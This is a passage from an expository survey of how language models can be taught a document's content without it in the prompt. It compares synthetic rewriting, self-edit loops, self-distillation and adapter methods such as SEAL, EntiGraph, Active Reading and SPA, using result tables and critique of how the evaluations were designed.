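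The amount of generated text had a larger effect. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives 58.2% for SEAL with five sets of notes per passage, and reports 70.7% with 27 sets.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. Zweiger and colleagues tried five instructions in the single-passage test:

| Instruction | Before the loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
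| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite the passage as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Asking for rewrites or for a long list of implications, without reinforcement, gave a higher score than two rounds of the loop with the original instruction. The loop still improved results for every instruction, by 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points.

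In SEAL, questions and answers gave the lowest score before the loop, although they were the best kind of data in *New News*. The amount of data may explain part of this, since SEAL's model rewrote each passage as questions only once, while *New News* used 1,024 examples per news item. The tests also differ. SQuAD tests details stated in a passage, which a full rewrite is likely to preserve, while many *New News* questions test consequences of the news.

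SEAL's loop takes a lot of computation. Each round trains and tests 750 temporary copies of the model, which took about six hours on two H100 processors. The loop also needs passages that come with questions and correct answers, which a company's manuals usually lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these test questions as well. Co-author Jyo Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new subjects or model designs.

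### Letting the model write the instructions

Since the instruction had such a large effect, the model might do better if it could choose its own. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. In each round, the model proposed five instructions for turning a passage into training data, along with settings such as the learning rate. The program then tested these proposals and trained the model on the most successful ones.

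In one version, the model had no access to earlier attempts. In the other, its prompt included the two best and two worst instructions so far. The record of past instructions started with some based on SEAL's results, including the request for rewrites. The table shows closed-book accuracy on 200 passages, each learned separately.

| Instructions | Before the loop | Best round | After four rounds |
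|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's request for implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| SEAL's request for rewrites | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| The model's own, without a record | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| The model's own, with a record | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The model's instructions never beat the simple request for rewrites. Without a record, it ended up with instructions to write metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which are unlikely to preserve the details needed to answer SQuAD questions. With a record, it recovered from a very bad start, which the researchers attribute to an excessive learning rate. Its best instruction was to write paraphrases in several formats, followed by implications, which mostly combined the two successful examples the model had been given.

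In both versions, the five proposals soon became nearly identical. In the version with the record, their average similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The loop trained the model to imitate a few winning proposals, so it stopped generating alternatives. Cheong and colleagues think the method needs an explicit reward for new ideas.

Their results also cast doubt on the loop. In the original experiment, it improved the notes produced by the request for rewrites, but here it lowered the score by almost ten points. The rewrites became shorter over the rounds, perhaps because shorter ones contained fewer errors, but they may also have left out more facts. However, Cheong and colleagues also changed the original setup by leaving the original passage out of the training data, using a newer model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, and keeping two successful examples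 per passage instead of one, so it's unclear which change caused the decline.

### Better answers or a larger adapter

Both SEAL studies used short passages. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters for a small Gemma 4 model on collections of up to 99 documents. A stronger language model extracted claims from each document and wrote ten questions about every claim, eight for training and two for testing. Each adapter trained first on the documents and their paraphrases, then on the training questions.

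On 15 documents, the first version of this data gave a closed-book accuracy of 55.6%. Many answers were long clauses, and many questions asked about trivia. After Figuerola Hurtado shortened the answers to one to six words and removed trivia and duplicates, accuracy rose to 84.2%. Doubling the adapter's rank, which sets the size of its added matrices, had raised accuracy by only about three points.

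Some of that improvement may come from an easier test. The training and test questions came from the same claims, so removing trivia and shortening answers changed the test as well as the training data. Figuerola Hurtado checked whether the scoring rule simply favoured short answers and found that their advantage was even larger under exact matching. But short answers are also easier to reproduce, and only a comparison on a fixed set of questions could separate this effect from better learning.

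With larger collections, the size of the adapter mattered more:

| Documents | Rank | Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 0.00004 | 71.1% |
| 50 | 64 | 0.00004 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 128 | 0.00004 | 64.0% |
| 99 | 128 | 0.00004 | 55.2% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00004 | 46.7% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00002 | 61.6% |

Doubling the adapter's rank raised accuracy by 14 points on 50 documents. On 99 documents, it lowered accuracy at first and helped only after Figuerola Hurtado halved the learning rate. Rewriting the questions and answers for the 51 older documents then raised accuracy from 61.6% to 68.4%, about as much as the larger adapter had. The title's claim that quality matters more than capacity therefore fits the 15-document collection better than the larger ones. Each result comes from a single run.

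Figuerola Hurtado also compared the 15-document adapter with retrieval. A keyword search program called BM25 selected five passages for each question, and the original model answered from them. The original model scored 58.9%, compared with 84.2% for the adapter. Even when it received the correct passage, it scored only 65.6%.

This appears to reverse Ovadia and colleagues' result, but the comparison favours the adapter. Scores depended on close overlap with the reference answer, and only the adapter had been trained to answer in that style. The correct passage was among the five search results 86% of the time, so many of the errors came from reading and answering rather than from search. Some of these errors may have been correct answers in different words. A fairer comparison would first train the reading model on questions about unrelated documents.

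### Learning the answers or the content

A model trained on generated questions that resemble the test questions may score well by learning only a set of answers, rather than the document. This is a serious problem for Figuerola Hurtado's results, because the eight training questions and two test questions about each claim have the same answer. The adapter's 84.2% score shows that it could recognise new wordings of questions it was trained on, but is little evidence that it learned facts the training questions didn't cover.

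SEAL is less exposed to this problem. People wrote the SQuAD questions before the experiment, and the model didn't see them when it wrote notes about the test passages. The loop may still have taught the model which kinds of detail SQuAD questions cover, since it was rewarded for answers to other SQuAD questions. That skill might not help with a different kind of test. However, notes written as questions and answers did worse than rewrites both before and after the loop. They should have done best if similarity to the test were the main reason for the gains.

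The mathematics questions in *New News* are the best evidence that models can learn content this way. Some of the generated questions about addiplication probably resembled the test question, but memorised answers would be wrong when the numbers changed, so a model would have to learn the rule and apply it to answer reliably. The hand-written tests used multiple choice, unlike the generated examples, so practice with the test format can't explain the result.

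The weaker results in other subjects are harder to interpret, because accuracy alone doesn't show why the model did worse. A question about whether we are alone in the universe, for example, doesn't mention the astrophysicist or the Morse code signal. The model may have stored the news but failed to recall it, as Jang and colleagues' model did when a question about a capital took an unfamiliar form. It may also have needed generated questions that happened to cover the same consequence.

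In a stricter test, the training questions would cover only some of a document's facts, and the test questions would cover the rest in a new format. Pulici and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test came close to this. On that test, the adapters gained slightly from the article but not from practice questions alone.

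## Can a model be trained to answer as if the text were still there?

A self-written answer records only one of the answers a model could have given with the text in its prompt. Distillation uses the probabilities that this model, called the teacher, gives to each possible next word at every point in an answer. A copy called the student learns to give the same probabilities without the text. Because the student never has the text in its prompt, contextual shadowing can't make the answers predictable.

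### The loss for one word

The loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the answer:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | c, q, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) × log [p(v | c, q, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) / s(v | q, a₁…aᵢ₋₁)]

Here c is the text, q is the question, and a₁ to a_N are the N tokens of the answer. The sum over v covers every token in the model's vocabulary. p is the teacher's probability for v given the text, and s is the student's probability for v without it. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

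Suppose we ask a model who designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam, and the first word of its answer can only be "Dora", "The" or "John". "Dora" begins the right name, "The" could begin "The designer was Dora Pellick", and "John" begins a wrong name. The probabilities are invented.

| First word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.05) = 1.847 |
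| The | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 × log(0.28 / 0.45) = −0.133 |
| John | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.50) = −0.064 |

The contributions add up to 1.650. Training lowers this sum by raising the student's probability for "Dora", lowering it a lot for "John" and lowering it a little for "The".

In ordinary fine-tuning on a written answer that starts with "Dora", the loss on that word is −log 0.05, or 3.00. The loss reaches zero only when "Dora" has a probability of 1, so training lowers the probability of "The" as well as "John", although "The" is also a good start. Even if the student matched the teacher, the loss would still be 0.36, and training would keep changing the weights. Many different written answers would eventually average out to the teacher's probabilities, but distillation provides those probabilities all at once. Where the text makes no difference to the next word, the distillation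 loss is close to zero and training changes little, which is one reason researchers also use distillation to limit forgetting.

### Distilling documents through questions

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, applied this to facts from documents and called it prompt distillation. Earlier work had mostly used the technique to teach models instructions or a style of answering. The procedure has four steps:

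1. The model reads a paragraph and writes up to five trivia questions that make sense without it.
2. With the paragraph in its prompt, the model answers each question.
3. The teacher, which is the unchanged model, processes the paragraph, question and answer, and gives its probabilities for every token of the answer.
4. The student, which is the same model with a LoRA adapter, processes only the question and answer, and training adjusts the adapter to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

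The written answers don't have to be correct, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, not from the words. If an answer goes wrong, those probabilities show how to continue from the mistake. The researchers therefore generated answers with a setting that makes unlikely words more common. This helped distillation but made ordinary fine-tuning worse.

They tested the method on Squadshifts, a set of reading questions about Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and Reddit posts. Each collection had about 200 documents and 1,000 test questions, which a larger model reworded so that they made sense without the document. The model being trained generated 30 times as many training questions as there were test questions, using the documents but without access to the test questions. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training questions, with more careful written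 answers. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, as graded by a language model.

| Method | Amazon | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no text | 22.1% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 20.8% |
| Trained on the plain documents | 39.5% | 63.1% | 52.6% | 30.9% |
| Trained on written answers | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 79.5% |
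| Untrained, with retrieval | 86.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 78.6% |
| Untrained, with the right document | 94.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 84.3% |

Prompt distillation closed 88% to 92% of the accuracy gap between answering with no text and answering with the right document. Most of this gain came from using questions and answers, since training on written answers closed 74% to 82% of the gap. Matching the teacher's probabilities as well added 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy.

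Distillation also needed fewer training questions. On the New York Times articles, ordinary fine-tuning required 200 training questions per test question to reach 93.3% accuracy, about what distillation achieved with 30. Using the larger Llama 3 70B as the teacher lowered accuracy on three of the four collections. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that some of the student's training then went into imitating the larger model's style.

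Distillation's near tie with retrieval depends on the grading. When an answer counted only if it contained the exact reference wording, distillation was 6 to 8 points behind retrieval on three collections, though still ahead on Reddit. This stricter measure favours retrieval, because a model with the text in its prompt can copy the wording.

### Which model should write the training answers?

In prompt distillation, a teacher model with the text in its prompt writes the answers used to train a student model without the text. At test time the student has to write its own answers, and it may start one in a way that training never covered. One solution is to have the student write the training answers too, while the teacher supplies the probabilities for each token.

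Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, identify a weakness in that approach. Asked about a particular company's marketing team, the student may start by describing marketing teams in general. The teacher then mostly continues that description, so its probabilities contain little information about the company. On one set of chemistry questions, the average loss was 3.3 times as high in the first quarter of the student's answers as in the last.

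In speculative self-distillation, the student writes each token unless the student's and teacher's probabilities differ by more than a set threshold, in which case the teacher writes it. The loss covers every token, whichever model wrote it. In training on a memo about an invented company, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens at the start and 1% to 5% by the end.

The teacher's prompt contained the question and its correct answer, but no source document. For the company memo and a Wikipedia article about Cyclone Ditwah, the student trained on over 1,100 questions about each document, so it could learn the document through the answers. The third test, Science Q&A, has 2,674 training questions and 507 test questions in undergraduate chemistry, and no single document supplies the answers. In one question, the model must pick which of four molecules could produce a given compound, and the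 solution is to find the option that contains the compound's structure. A model that improves on such questions has learned to do a task, which is not evidence that it can learn a document.

| Method on Science Q&A | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Untrained, with four solved questions in the prompt | 65.9% | 58.4% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 64.6% | 73.2% |
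| Speculative self-distillation | 66.3% | 75.5% |

The gains over the untrained models were 16 and 30 points. The untrained 4B model scored 12.8% when the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, so comparing against that score would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Training also shortened the model's answers from an average of 2,864 tokens to 508.

The method beat retrieval in this test, but Talaei and colleagues caution that their search program retrieved solved training questions, not source documents. The result therefore doesn't show that training is generally better than retrieval. The method's small lead over distillation on the student's own answers is also weak evidence, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test questions, and the new method had more settings to adjust. The new method scored 1.35 points lower than this form of distillation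 on the memo, and the two were almost equal on the Wikipedia article.

Its clearer advantage is that it needed 38% to 69% fewer answer tokens in training to come close to or match the best accuracy of distillation on the student's own answers. On Science Q&A with the 4B model, reaching that accuracy took 130 minutes instead of 414, but it used two processors instead of one, so it saved about 37% of the processor time.

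### An adapter without a training run

All these methods need a new training run for new documents. For Llama 3 8B, distilling one Squadshifts collection took about 24 hours on one processor. *Encode Once, Answer Many* describes CLIK, a network that turns a text directly into an adapter. A frozen model, Qwen3-4B, first processes the text. CLIK, which has about a billion weights, then converts the model's internal states into 21 million adapter weights in a single pass.

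The researchers trained CLIK with the distillation loss on 9.67 million web passages, each with five generated questions. The teacher had the passage in its prompt, while the student had only the adapter CLIK produced from that passage. Training adjusted CLIK so it would produce better adapters for any text. The training took 39,000 processor-hours.

After that, CLIK needs 0.43 seconds to produce an adapter for a text of 2,048 tokens, compared with 0.18 seconds for the model to read the text. The model can then answer questions about the text quickly, but it is just as fast if it caches the results of its first reading. The adapter takes up less memory at this length, 40.5 megabytes compared with 288 for the cache, although the cache is smaller for texts shorter than 288 tokens. When the model handled questions about 32 texts at once, it generated answers about 60% faster with adapters than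 with the texts in its prompts.

The table gives F1 scores when the instructions asked for the answer alone. The last three sets contain multi-hop questions.

| Question set | No text | CLIK | Text in the prompt | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 46.3 | 71.1 | 56% |
| ROPES | 35.6 | 49.4 | 57.1 | 64% |
| DROP | 7.6 | 14.3 | 37.1 | 23% |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 28.7 | 65.2 | 18% |
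| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 31% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.5 | 29.2 | 47.5 | 43% |

CLIK beat two earlier networks of this kind on every set but remained well behind the model with the text. Some of the gap arises because CLIK was trained to give long answers and F1 penalises extra words. On SQuAD, its answers included on average 82% of the words in the reference answer, not far below the 90% for the model with the text.

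An attempt to update an adapter during a conversation failed. The researchers gave CLIK the previous adapter and the latest question and answer, without the original text, and the F1 score on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. They had not trained CLIK to make such updates. For now, if a document changes, CLIK has to produce a new adapter from the whole text.

### Choosing among stored adapters

Someone with many documents also needs a way to pick the right adapter for each question. Using one adapter for all the documents is simpler, but Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* that distilling documents into the same adapter one after another gave F1 scores below 1 on SQuAD.

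They instead trained a separate adapter for each document, with 1,000 generated questions. For each new question, a search program finds the three most relevant documents, and a small network chooses one of their adapters. The table shows scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5. NarrativeQA contains questions about stories and is scored with ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap.

| Method | SQuAD, 0.5B | SQuAD, 7B | NarrativeQA, 0.5B | NarrativeQA, 7B |
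|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text or adapter | 9.6 | 22.0 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Right document in the prompt | 57.7 | 85.4 | 40.7 | 56.0 |
| Three retrieved documents in the prompt | 42.6 | 72.2 | 21.1 | 47.4 |
| Right adapter | 50.1 | 57.0 | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| Adapter chosen from three | 43.1 | 46.6 | 24.5 | 28.5 |

With the small model, a chosen adapter did as well as retrieved text on SQuAD and slightly better on NarrativeQA, but with the larger model it did much worse on both. The larger model was far better at reading, but its adapters improved much less. On SQuAD, the right adapter recovered 84% of the gap for the small model and 55% for the large one. Zheng and colleagues used the same training settings for both sizes, so other settings might have suited the larger model better.

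Adapters can also worsen a model's answers to questions unrelated to the documents. The 7B model scored 85.2% on a test of common sense without an adapter, but 72.4% when it always used the one the search program ranked first. The researchers added a check that switches the adapter off when the model is too uncertain about the first word of its answer. This raised the score to 79.4%, still almost six points below the original model.

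Selecting an adapter from three candidates and answering with it took about 1/415 of the computation needed to answer with the retrieved texts in the prompt, at a length of 4,000 tokens. This figure excludes training the adapters and storing them, and the researchers list storage as a limitation. The SQuAD passages averaged 159 tokens, so each adapter took up far more space than the passage it replaced.

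### Does distillation only compress the prompt?

The loss trains a student to match a teacher that has the text in its prompt. If the student matched the teacher on every possible question, it could reverse and combine facts equally well, and it wouldn't matter whether we called this compression or generalisation. But training compares the two models only on the generated questions. If these ask who designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam, distillation should teach the student to name the designer, because the teacher can read the answer in the text. None of the four papers reports separate scores for reversed questions, so it is unclear whether the student could still name the designer if the training questions asked only what that person designed.

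The Squadshifts scores give little evidence of how well the model would answer new kinds of question. It trained on about 150 questions per document, 30 for every test question, and these may have covered most of what was tested. Kujanpää and colleagues ran a harder test with HotpotQA, where each training question came from a single paragraph but the test questions required facts from several. Llama 3 8B scored 53.0% before training, 68.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on written answers and 73.7% after distillation. The untrained model scored 79.5% with retrieval, so distillation achieved 78% of the gain from retrieval, compared with at least 95% on each Squadshifts collection. Much of what the model learned transferred to the harder questions, though ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions also achieved most of that transfer.

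CLIK provides cleaner evidence that an adapter can store the content of a text, because it produces the adapter without any questions about that text. In one test, the researchers made two copies of a passage that differed in one invented fact, and asked the model the same question with each copy's adapter. The model answered correctly with 72.5% of the adapters, and with both adapters in 56.3% of the pairs. With the passages in the prompt instead, the figures were 93.8% and 88.6%. On passages about fictional people and places, it answered 67.4% of questions correctly with the adapter and 91.4% with the text.

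These adapters helped much less with combining facts, recovering only 18% of the gap on HotpotQA. The two HotpotQA results aren't directly comparable, because the models, scoring and documents differ. The most important difference may be in the instructions, since Kujanpää and colleagues let the model write up to 500 tokens, so it could state one fact before looking for the next, while the CLIK test asked for the answer alone. CLIK's low score may therefore reflect the difficulty that Balesni and colleagues found with combining new facts without written steps, as well as facts missing from the adapter.

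## How far does rewriting a document many times go?

Distillation still depends on a set of questions, and a model may learn little that the questions don't cover. Yang and colleagues tried to teach a model the content of documents without choosing questions. In their method, EntiGraph, one language model writes about 350 tokens of new text for every token of the source, and another model is trained on that text with the ordinary next-word loss. EntiGraph is meant to produce the kind of variety that made the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies easy for a model to use, but it starts from real documents that exist in only one version.

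### Writing about pairs and triples

EntiGraph has two steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. It reads the document again, together with two or three of these entities, and writes about how they are related in the document.

EntiGraph's second step runs for every pair of entities and for some of the triples. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short article can produce a lot of text. EntiGraph changes the request each time, whereas asking for another paraphrase leaves the model to find something new to write.

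Yang and colleagues applied the method to 265 articles and short books from a reading test called QuALITY. The method turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result for two passes, with some general text mixed in to limit forgetting. Each test question has four options, and the model could reason in writing before it chose one.

| Model | Text available during the test | Accuracy |
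|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with EntiGraph | None | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with EntiGraph | Retrieved passages | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
| GPT-4 | The whole article | 86.09% |

If we take the untrained model's score with retrieval as the ceiling, the share of the gap that training recovered is

(56.22 − 39.49) / (60.35 − 39.49) = 16.73 / 20.86 = 80%

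The score with search could have been higher, though. The search program almost always found a passage from the right article, but not necessarily the one with the answer. Llama 3 8B is also much worse at answering questions from a text than GPT-4, which gained 35 points from having the article. A model better at this would have gained more from search, leaving a larger gap to close.

Training and retrieval together worked better than either alone, although training added only about two points to the retrieval score.

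The model did worse after training on the original articles alone than it did with no training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of text harmed its general ability and that it learned little from seeing only one version of each fact. Training on paraphrases worked better, but accuracy rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

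The benefit extended beyond multiple-choice questions. After further training to follow instructions, the models summarised articles from memory, given only the title and author. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original articles mainly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important true claims with only a small increase in false ones.

Text on this scale could also contain many errors. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, reports what Yang found by checking 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph text. About half were subjective, which is unsurprising when the instructions ask how abstract ideas relate. The articles supported 94% of the rest. Most of these articles are fairly easy to read, and Yang expects more errors with harder material such as research papers.

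The thesis also compares the generated text's wording with the source's. About 3.7% of the four-token sequences in EntiGraph's text also appeared in the original article, compared with 3.0% for the paraphrases. The paraphrases were at least as far from the original wording on this measure, so new wording alone can't explain why EntiGraph worked better.

### Filling in a graph

Yang and colleagues explain why rewriting helps, even though it adds no information beyond the source, with a simplified model that treats a document as a set of entities joined by arrows. Each arrow is a relation that the document states. The student (the model being trained) memorises every relation in its training text and learns nothing else.

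Suppose a document has four entities and states three relations:

Dora Pellick → Port Hallam → Ossel → Kell Sea

An example document contains three facts: Pellick designed the lighthouse at Port Hallam, Port Hallam is on the island of Ossel, and Ossel is in the Kell Sea. These four entities form 12 ordered pairs, so a student trained on the document alone learns 3 of 12 relations, or 25%.

In each round of rewriting, the generator picks one of the 12 pairs at random. If a path of arrows leads from the first entity to the second, the generator adds an arrow from the first entity to every later one on the path. If there is no path, it adds nothing. For example, if it picks Dora Pellick and the Kell Sea, it writes that her lighthouse is on Ossel and that her lighthouse is in the Kell Sea.

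Three relations follow from the document but don't appear in it. Two of the 12 possible picks add the link from Pellick to Ossel. Only one pick adds her link to the Kell Sea, and only one adds Port Hallam's. After t rounds, the expected share of relations that the student knows is

accuracy = [6 − (10/12)ᵗ − 2 × (11/12)ᵗ] / 12

| Rounds of rewriting | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 37.3% |
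| 12 | 43.2% |
| 24 | 47.8% |
| 48 | 49.7% |

The first six rounds add 12 points, while the last 24 add only two, because by then most picks repeat something the student has already learned. Accuracy can't exceed 50%, since the other six pairs run against the arrows. But a real generator prompted about Pellick and Port Hallam can mention them in either order, so EntiGraph might help with reversed questions too, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

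In large random graphs, accuracy first rises in proportion to the amount of text. Growth then slows until each doubling of the text adds about the same amount of accuracy, and finally accuracy levels off. EntiGraph's measured accuracy matched the second stage up to 455 million tokens, and a curve of the predicted form, a sum of exponentials, fits it closely. This fit is only weak support for the explanation, because a sum of exponentials with fitted parameters can match many curves that rise and flatten.

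In this simplified model, the generator does all the reasoning, and the student memorises the conclusions. The student gets no better at connecting two facts that the generator left unconnected. Real models seem to be similar. Karmim and colleagues found that training on two-hop statements about some people didn't help with two-hop questions about others, and Chaudhry and colleagues found the same for added inferences about nonsense facts. Yang also describes EntiGraph as a way to teach a model facts without changing its underlying capability.

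One example points the other way. EntiGraph never generates text about two articles at once, but the trained model could compare a journalist's article on dentistry with the same writer's piece on the film *Fight Club*. However, the model could write a long answer, so it could have recalled each article in turn.

### Study strategies for each document

EntiGraph treats a history article and a technical manual the same way. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model propose study strategies for each document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing an analogy or linking a new fact to something familiar. The model then applies each strategy separately to produce training text. In a second version, the model is also told what kind of test to expect, such as a trivia contest, and generates some possible questions before it proposes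 strategies.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each method and tested it on SimpleWikiQA, which has 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which has questions about companies' financial filings. The table gives closed-book accuracy except in the last row. The middle column covers the FinanceBench questions that mostly require finding a fact in the filings.

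| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding facts | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, no test named | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test named | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| None, with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

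On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading recovered the whole gap. As with EntiGraph, the ceiling is low, because the untrained 8B model makes poor use of the documents in its prompt. A 70B instruction-tuned model given the same documents scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, the better version of Active Reading recovered 77% of the gap on fact-finding questions but only 54% across all questions, because it helped less with those that require numerical or logical reasoning.

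Active Reading's texts repeated each other less than the other methods' texts, which Lin and colleagues think is why they worked better. The amount of relevant text doesn't explain the difference. The researchers checked whether the generated text contained the answers to a sample of 100 questions. After about 75 pieces of text per document, all the methods covered most of the answers, and the question-and-answer data covered the most. Models trained on that data still recalled fewer facts than those trained on Active Reading's texts, even though their training data contained nearly all of them.

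### A trillion tokens about Wikipedia

The SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 16 times as many other articles, the score fell sharply. The model's answers were still plausible but often wrong. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one version of the model named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year and appears in the same article. Using a learning rate 30 times as high and much more general text restored the score.

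They then generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles, about 170,000 per article. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for four passes on this text and an equal amount of general text, eight trillion tokens in all.

| Model | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
| The same model after the trillion-token run | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
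| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |

SimpleWikiQA is a subset of SimpleQA. On SimpleQA's obscure questions, the trained model beat one with 50 times as many parameters, but it remained far behind on the more ordinary questions in the other two sets. Its SimpleQA score of 23.5% is far below the 66.3% that the same base model reached on SimpleWikiQA when its training covered only the relevant articles. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because SimpleQA includes some questions without a Wikipedia source and the large run generated less text per article. But the drop in the smaller experiment suggests that the number of documents matters too, so high recall on a small collection is a poor guide to how well the same method will work on a large one.

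### Seven fixed prompts

Active Reading and EntiGraph both need an intermediate step before they generate any training text. Tang and colleagues argue that a good set of fixed instructions makes this step unnecessary. Their method, SPA, has seven prompts, loosely based on research into how people learn:

- Explain the key concepts.
- Draw up a mind map.
- List the implications.
- Write questions and answers that require critical thinking.
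- Turn the text into a case study.
- Write a discussion between two readers.
- Explain the text as a teacher would.

Each prompt produces a seventh of the training text. The table compares SPA with other methods that used the same number of training tokens. SQuAD here means the 200 short passages from the SEAL experiments. MultiHop-RAG contains questions that draw on several articles from a set of 609.

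| Method | SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.3% | 39.3% | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – | – |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

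On SQuAD, SPA scored within 0.1 points of the same model with the passage in its prompt. SPA had the highest score in every column, but several of its leads are small. One percentage point on SQuAD is about ten questions. On QuALITY, the EntiGraph score comes from the original paper. When Tang and colleagues trained on EntiGraph's published text, they got 54.5% with the original code and 55.6% with their own, so repeating an experiment can evidently change the score by more than the 0.8 points between the two methods in the table. SPA led in both reruns, by 2.1 and 1.4 points, and its text came from a generator that costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

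The results support only the modest claim that fixed prompts can match multi-stage methods, so the extra stage needs evidence that it helps. Active Reading did much worse than SPA on QuALITY, and Tang and colleagues looked for the reason by testing each strategy separately on five documents. Many of the model's proposed strategies left the student no better than before training, or worse. The seven fixed prompts had a higher average on all five documents. But five documents with 10 to 20 questions each are a small sample, and on SQuAD the two methods were almost equal.

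Using all seven prompts matters less than expected from the theory behind them. With 22 million tokens on SQuAD, the full set scored 87.7%, while two of the prompts alone, implications and critical-thinking questions, scored 88.2%. On QuALITY, the same two scored slightly below the full set.

Paraphrases did far better on SQuAD than the EntiGraph experiments on QuALITY would suggest, probably because SQuAD's questions are about stated details, which a paraphrase preserves. QuALITY's texts average about 5,000 tokens, and its questions often require an interpretation, such as what the author thinks about something, which an ordinary paraphrase is less likely to spell out.

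The MultiHop-RAG scores are only weak evidence that students can combine facts from different articles, even though SPA rewrites each article separately and so doesn't combine the facts for them. The untrained models already scored 61% and 73%, so many answers were easy to guess or already known. Some questions also give several clues to the same answer. One describes Alameda Research by its assets, its losses and its role as a payment processor, and a model might identify the company from one of these clues without linking a chain of facts. Dai and colleagues' models likewise did far better when several facts pointed to one answer than when they had to use one fact to find the next.

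### Variety and its limits

SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's study notes, did best in SPA's comparison when there was little generated text. As the amount of text grew, SEAL levelled off while the other methods kept improving. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's notes had become very repetitive. Repetitive text compresses further, and an ordinary file-compression program could shrink SEAL's text by a factor of 19, compared with 4.4 for SPA's.

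Another of their results suggests that the reinforcement learning was the cause. Given a request for implications similar to SEAL's, but without reinforcement learning, the same model wrote 22 million tokens that brought the student to 85.5%. SEAL reached 74.2% with 120 million tokens. Its training rewarded each set of notes separately, so it did not encourage variety between sets. Cheong and colleagues saw a related problem when the instructions their model proposed became nearly identical.

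The content of the training text must matter as well as its variety. On SQuAD, the question-and-answer text was more repetitive than the paraphrases (it compressed by a factor of 9.0, compared with 5.1) but gave a higher score. On QuALITY, Active Reading's text was the most varied but gave the lowest score among the trained models.

### Does a stronger generator help?

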